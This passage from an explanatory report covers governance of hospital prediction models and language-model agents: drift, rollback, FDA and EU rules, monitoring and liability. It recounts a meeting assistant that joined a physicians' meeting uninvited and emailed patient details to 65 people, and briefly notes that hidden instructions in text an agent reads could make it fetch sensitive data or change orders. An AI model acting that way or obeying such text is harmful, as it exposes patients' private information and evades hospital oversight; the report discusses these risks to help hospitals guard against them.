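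A real model must estimate risk for many kinds of patients, so it would need a larger holdout set. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate the best size by balancing the harm to patients without scores against the harm from an inaccurate model. Under their assumptions, the total harm can grow more slowly than the population, so a population eight times as large would have about four times the harm. This favours national scores such as SPARRA over models for a single hospital.

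The risk of withholding scores from a hold-out group also depends on how soon harm could occur. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) contrasts SPARRA, which predicts admissions over a year, with the Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts may prompt life-saving treatment within minutes. If the sepsis alerts work, withholding them is much riskier than withholding a SPARRA score. For many alerts, however, nobody has shown a benefit. Withholding these alerts from a randomly chosen group would test whether they work and provide retraining data unaffected by them. Once good evidence shows that an alert saves lives, withholding it becomes much harder to justify.

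### Silent mode and rollback

Running a new version in silent mode lets a hospital check its inputs, alert rate and agreement with the old version on live data. Silent mode doesn't remove treatment feedback if staff can still see the old version's alerts. In the example with a 60% untreated risk, staff would continue treating patients because of the old model's alerts, and 30% would deteriorate. The new model's estimate of 30% would match the observed rate in silent mode, and the harm would begin only after the new model replaced the old one.

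Hospitals should therefore examine the patients on whom the old and new versions disagree, especially those the new version would stop flagging. If those patients' readings are still alarming, clinicians can review how many were treated after an alert. Hospitals can also introduce the new version on a few randomly chosen wards first.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one fails. The hospital needs to have kept the old model together with its threshold and data-processing code, since an old model with a new threshold is effectively a third version. Rollback can restore the software within minutes, but outcomes from the failed period stay in the data, and the next retraining should account for them. The older model may also be out of date, so a hospital that returns to it during an epidemic could replace one bad set of alerts with another.

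### Drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent can drift even if the patients, treatments and records stay the same. Its supplier may replace the underlying model, hospital staff may edit its instructions, and the agent may accumulate notes from earlier cases. Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their proposal because monitoring is still unsolved even for simpler predictive models.

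Guan and colleagues describe a test in which researchers asked GPT-4 questions from a radiology training exam and repeated them several months later. GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those changes were probably ordinary variation between runs, like the differences between Sentinel's repeated runs on the same home readings.

To separate drift from inconsistency, a hospital can keep a fixed set of past cases and run both the old and new agents on each case several times. Suppose two runs of the old agent disagree about whether to send an alert in 8% of cases. If the old and new agents also disagree in about 8%, the change has probably made little difference, but if they disagree in 20%, the hospital should review the cases behind the increase. The set should include patients who don't need an alert, because otherwise a new agent that sends more alerts would look better.

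Small edits to an agent's instructions need the same testing as a new model. Telling the agent to "avoid unnecessary alerts" could change its effective alert threshold without changing any number in the settings. Edits that improve performance on one task can also reduce it on another, as when instructions written for one medical benchmark lowered a model's score on a different one. A hospital can fully roll back an agent only if it has saved the agent's instructions, tools, memory and model version together. Even then, full rollback may be impossible if an outside supplier has withdrawn the old model.

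An agent's memory could also recreate the treatment feedback without retraining. Suppose an agent sends an alert about a patient, a doctor treats the patient successfully, and the agent stores a note that the alert was false because no transfer followed. When another patient has similar readings, the agent finds the note and sends no alert. After enough successful treatments, its memory would contain many such notes and few examples of what happens without treatment.

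No study described here has measured this effect in a hospital, but the risk follows from how such notes would record outcomes. A safer note would record that the patient improved after oxygen and a change of antibiotic, and that her outcome without them is unknown. Staff can test for the problem by running the agent on the same past cases twice, once with its accumulated memory and once with an empty one. If the accumulated memory leads to fewer alerts for patients who went on to deteriorate without treatment, the hospital should correct or clear the notes before using the agent again.

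## Legal duties and hospital governance

Someone has to decide whether a retrained model is safe to release, whether to clear an agent's memory and when to switch off a failing alert. The law settles fewer of these questions than hospital staff might expect. In the United States, whether an alert system gets reviewed outside the hospital before staff rely on it depends mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device.

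### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. Software escapes device rules only if it meets all four criteria:

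1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as the waveform of an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

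The FDA lists software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and notifies staff as an example of a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The agency reasons that people with little time can't properly check a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias. A sepsis alert is therefore still a device even if it comes with an excellent explanation, since a nurse may not have time to read the explanation.

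Ruth Hale's alert would be a device too. The FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern, as in its example of software that uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to find deteriorating patients. Vital signs that nurses take at separate checks generally aren't a pattern, so a system that used only those might meet the first criterion. But Hale's alert is urgent because it predicts death or intensive care within 24 hours. Similarly, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for certain software that predicts future cardiovascular events, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

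The line is unclear for longer periods. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical". The revision moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the agency's overall approach. A legal analysis in the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many healthcare settings. One FDA example supports that reading, because the agency treats predicting heart-failure admissions from daily readings as urgent.

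The FDA does not review reminders to order HbA1c tests for patients with diabetes, provided the reminders follow practice guidelines and clinicians can check the basis for them. The diabetes outreach list in the invented clinic would probably be exempt too, since a nurse can look up each patient's diagnosis and last test. The FDA would then not check whether the query leaves out patients like Carla.

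The same 2016 law separately excludes administrative software, including software for population health management and for predicting future costs from past insurance claims. The racially biased algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost would probably fall into this category. Software can therefore affect the care of millions of people without review as a medical device.

Whether a language-model agent is a medical device depends on each of its functions. ICUGuardian's hourly treatment alerts would make it a device if a company sold it to American hospitals. Its 12-hour summaries alone might not need review, because the FDA accepts some patient reports and summaries. When a product combines both kinds of function, the agency assesses the device function. An agent that ordered tests without approval would also fail the third criterion. Covington lists AI among the guidance's gaps, and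 the guidance does not specifically address agents that keep a memory or give different results on repeated runs.

Device status also doesn't guarantee that the FDA has reviewed a product in use. The agency authorised its first AI sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024, after hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis model for years. The guidance shows where the FDA intends to act, but it is not legally binding.

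### Approving updates in advance

A maker usually needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed makers to avoid repeated reviews with a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device and, once the FDA has authorised both, can make the listed changes without another application. According to the FDA's guidance, each plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

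Suppose a company sells a sepsis model to the hospital with four sepsis cases a day. The company's plan might allow it to retrain the model every three months on new records with the same inputs. It could release a new version only if that version sent at most 10% more alerts than the old one and its sensitivity on the latest quarter's cases was no more than five percentage points lower. Otherwise the hospital would keep the old version. The hospital has about 360 sepsis cases a quarter, enough to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about five points either way. That is barely precise enough to check the five-point limit, so the company would do better to pool cases from several hospitals.

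Continual learning could in principle fit such a plan, because the FDA allows plans for updates that software installs automatically. Testing would be difficult, since each nightly version would have only four new sepsis cases. The company could test each version on the same 360 older cases, which might take minutes, but those cases wouldn't show how the model handles a change that began last week. Nightly updates also create more chances for a bad version to pass the test. If the test wrongly passes one bad version in 40, that error has at most 12 chances to occur each year with monthly updates and 365 with nightly ones.

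Treatment feedback is even harder to check for, because an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal it. The protocol would need a holdout set or a clinical review of every patient the new version stops flagging. With these checks in the plan, the model is effectively updated in scheduled releases.

A plan must also keep the device within its intended use, so a maker couldn't use one to extend a model for adults to children. Replacing an agent's language model would be difficult to include, because nobody can assess in advance the effects of installing whatever model the supplier releases next. But a maker might get approval for a named replacement with a detailed test. The European Union's AI Act similarly doesn't require a new assessment for changes to a learning system if the provider specified them at the first assessment.

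### The repeal of federal disclosure rules

Until 28 December 2026, separate federal rules require some software companies to disclose information about their predictive tools. The rules apply to electronic record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to another National Law Review article.

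Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to show users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. They include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a definition that includes any output that results in a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis", which is broad enough to cover a language-model agent as well as a risk score.

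ONC's HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), repeals the model card requirement. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, confirms that most of the rule takes effect on 28 December. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it settled on removing 14. It kept the repeal of the model card requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will also no longer face certification audits of how they monitor drift.

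ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic accepts the first point but replies that the main readers were always the hospital staff who choose, approve and monitor software. A large majority of public comments opposed the repeal, and some made the same objection.

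The objection is strong. ONC's last argument works best for sepsis alerts, which the FDA treats as devices, and is much weaker for outreach lists that fall outside device law. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use characteristics such as race or sex as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The cost algorithm didn't use race as an input, so a hospital checking only for such inputs would have missed it.

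In June, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported that the health sector wanted the government's help with evaluating and governing AI tools. But four months later, ONC removed a source of information for that work.

Hospitals can still require disclosure of the 31 attributes in their contracts, and again with each update, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large health system can probably insist on this more easily than a rural hospital. The contract should also cover the details needed to interpret a performance figure, including how the maker defined sepsis, whether it measured performance per hospital stay or per prediction, and how many alerts to expect at each threshold. Hospitals need to test the model locally even with full disclosure, since the same sepsis model can need very different thresholds at different hospitals.

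### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on hospitals as well as software makers. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that a hospital using a "high-risk" system must follow the system's instructions, monitor how it works, keep its logs and ensure that the data the hospital feeds in are representative. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Many hospitals must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, and patients can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision. For most organisations, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

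The requirement that overseers have authority could matter most to nurses like Adam Hart, who had to argue against a sepsis protocol at the bedside. A hospital that names nurses as overseers but requires them to follow every alert wouldn't meet this requirement.

Dennstädt and colleagues told hospitals to prepare for August 2026, but that date is out of date. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The new date depends on why the system counts as high-risk:

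- The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually. These include emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services.
- They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, including many medical devices.

A sepsis alert would normally fall under the later date. European device law requires an independent assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and a ward-monitoring agent would also need one. A simple list of patients who are overdue for a test may be neither a device nor high-risk. But the earlier date might apply if a public health service used a model to decide who could enter a care programme.

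A sepsis alert will have to satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act. Dennstädt and colleagues describe the two as complementary, with device law covering clinical safety and performance and the AI Act covering transparency, bias and fundamental rights. A maker can combine much of the paperwork, but some duties remain separate. For example, the maker reports a faulty alert that contributes to a patient's death under device law, while the AI Act's reporting duty applies if the system unlawfully discriminates.

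Many hospitals need the extra time the delay gives them. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Device law already applies to sepsis alerts, so they are still regulated during the delay to 2028.

### How hospitals test and monitor their models

Surveys suggest that most American hospitals with predictive models do some local testing. Using the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Health Affairs* that 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey found that 71% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 82% reported evaluating them for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for performance after introduction.

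The increase is encouraging, but the two analyses may not have counted partial testing the same way. A hospital that tested one model once can also truthfully report an evaluation. The answers don't show whether the hospital measured false alerts at the threshold staff use, or whether anyone would notice if sensitivity later fell.

For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people: ten specialists in clinical information systems, five experts in law or ethics, three clinicians and three computer scientists. Nearly all discussed drift or flawed data, yet the researchers found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic centres. One medical information chief recalled that about five years earlier the hospital "weren't monitoring anything", so it began with annual checks.

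A "responsibility vacuum" occurs when several professions help introduce a model but none takes charge of maintaining it. In one case, a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. An alert model that used those results would have been wrong for just as long, even if its code was sound.

Owens and colleagues blame incentives more than ignorance. Hospitals fear being "left behind", so they spend money on new tools rather than maintenance. They may also avoid looking for failures because a hospital can sometimes escape liability for harm it didn't know about. The study can't show how common this is, because the researchers found participants through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, and all the participants were involved in research. But hospitals without such specialists probably monitor less.

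### Agents that nobody approved

A hospital can't monitor software it doesn't know about. In October, Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Health care's emerging risk* that 72% of 250 health security and AI officials surveyed said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. Agents were in regular use at 28% of organisations, and another 44% were testing them.

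The 72% figure is the share of respondents who reported unauthorised AI, including both agents and simpler tools, such as a chatbot that a doctor uses to draft letters. It doesn't mean that most healthcare agents are unauthorised. The survey was for Imprivata, which sells digital security and so benefits from concern about the problem. Still, even a much lower figure would be a problem for a hospital that believes its list of AI systems is complete.

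Bettelheim describes how, in 2024, an Otter meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. An agent with access to patient records could do more damage. For example, an outsider might hide instructions in text the agent reads, making it look up sensitive information or change an order.

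Unauthorised monitoring would also bypass every safeguard described so far. Suppose a ward doctor connects an agent to the record and asks it for a daily list of patients who might have sepsis. Nobody has tested the list on local patients, chosen a threshold or arranged cover for when the doctor is away. Nurses may start to assume that patients who aren't on the list are safe.

Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, recommends credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. These would limit what an approved agent can do, but they can't stop staff from running an unapproved one with their own passwords. Hospitals also need to check access logs for unusual activity, such as one account opening 300 charts in ten minutes, and to offer a quick approval process so that staff have less reason to bypass it.

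### Liability for a missed or wrong alert

If the nurse in charge had dismissed the alert about Ruth Hale and Hale had died the next day, her family could have brought claims against the nurse, the hospital and the software's maker. Few courts have ruled on cases like this, so the outcome would have been hard to predict.

A court would judge the nurse by what a reasonably careful nurse would have done. The family would point to a log showing that the alert arrived in time. The nurse could reply that most such alerts are false, and that she checked the patient and found her stable. This is a good defence unless she dismissed the alert without checking. Following an alert isn't a complete defence either, because a recommendation from the software doesn't make it reasonable to give fluids to a patient whose kidneys can't clear them.

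The main argument for holding clinicians responsible is that only they can examine the patient. But they usually didn't choose the software, its threshold or the number of alerts they must answer, which is the main argument against it. A nurse with 42 checks to do in a shift may make a mistake that better staffing would have prevented.

An American hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and it may also be liable for its own, such as introducing a model without testing it or ignoring evidence that the model had failed. Hospitals can count alerts, outcomes and missed cases without seeing a proprietary model's code. They can still object that they can't inspect the model, and the loss of the model cards strengthens that objection.

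A report showing that a model's sensitivity has fallen could become evidence against the hospital, which creates the incentive not to monitor that Owens and colleagues describe. Not monitoring is also risky, because negligence also covers dangers that a reasonable hospital would have discovered. Much published evidence shows that sepsis models perform differently at different sites, so a hospital that never tested its own would struggle to argue that a failure was unexpected. A report followed by a prompt correction is also useful evidence that the hospital took care.

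The maker knows how it trained the model and is often the only party able to repair it, which is a strong reason to hold it liable. In the United States, it may argue in its defence that software isn't a product under the relevant state's law, that a trained clinician stood between the software and the patient, or that the hospital caused the failure by changing the threshold or supplying bad data. Its contract may also make the hospital responsible for claims. Devices that pass the FDA's most demanding review are protected from many state lawsuits, but most AI devices reach the market by other routes.

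A new European directive will soon give patients a clearer claim against software makers. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must show a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The maker can be liable for defects that arise later from updates or continued learning under its control.

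It is fairest to hold each party responsible for the step it controlled. The maker should be responsible if its update lowered Hale's score, and the hospital if a broken laboratory feed did. To determine the cause, the hospital needs a record of the model version, inputs, threshold and staff response at the time of the alert. For a language-model agent, the record must also include its instructions and memory, because running it again may produce a different answer.

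### Five decisions that need a named person

Committees can advise on these questions, but they usually can't meet in the middle of the night to make an urgent decision, so the hospital should assign each decision to a named person with a deputy. The roles below are suggestions for Hale's hospital, and a small hospital might give several of them to the same person.

| Decision | Who decides | What they need first |
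|---|---|---|
| Approve a new system or version | Chief medical information officer | Results in silent mode on local patients; staff hours for the expected alerts |
| Change the alert threshold | Physician in charge of the rapid response service | Missed cases and false alerts at the old and new thresholds |
| Monitor performance | Senior data analyst | Outcomes, treatment records and a log of every alert |
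| Suspend the system | Senior clinician on duty | Written limits for stopping; a backup method |
| Report incidents | Patient safety officer | Alert log, software version and staff accounts |

Changing an alert threshold is a clinical decision because it trades false alerts against missed patients. A software engineer shouldn't make that decision alone, nor should the manufacturer make it through a routine update. Whoever decides should also confirm that the manufacturer's instructions allow the new setting, since an unapproved change could shift responsibility to the hospital.

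The analyst's job includes recording what staff did with the output. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from Medicare's trial of AI for deciding whether to authorise treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human review, so reviewers reversed more than half of the cases that the AI hadn't approved. Calculating this requires records of both the AI's decisions and the reviewers'. The analyst should report to someone who didn't champion the software, and should be able to directly contact the person who can suspend it.

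Hospital staff should agree in advance on when to suspend the system, such as when a laboratory feed has sent no data for two hours or when there are twice the usual number of alerts in a day. The clinician on duty should be able to stop the system without first proving that it has harmed someone. Stopping it can also cause harm if nurses have come to depend on it, so the hospital needs a backup, such as calculating the simpler NEWS score, and must tell every ward that the alerts are off.

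When the software is a device, American hospitals have ten working days to report a death it may have caused or contributed to, both to the FDA and to the maker, if known. They normally report serious injuries to the maker. Staff may not think of a missing alert as a device failure, so the patient safety officer should review unexpected deaths and intensive-care transfers for alerts that never came. An outreach list that isn't a device has no equivalent federal reporting channel. The hospital will have a record of a failure, such as a list that leaves out every uninsured patient with diabetes, only if its own reporting system covers the list.
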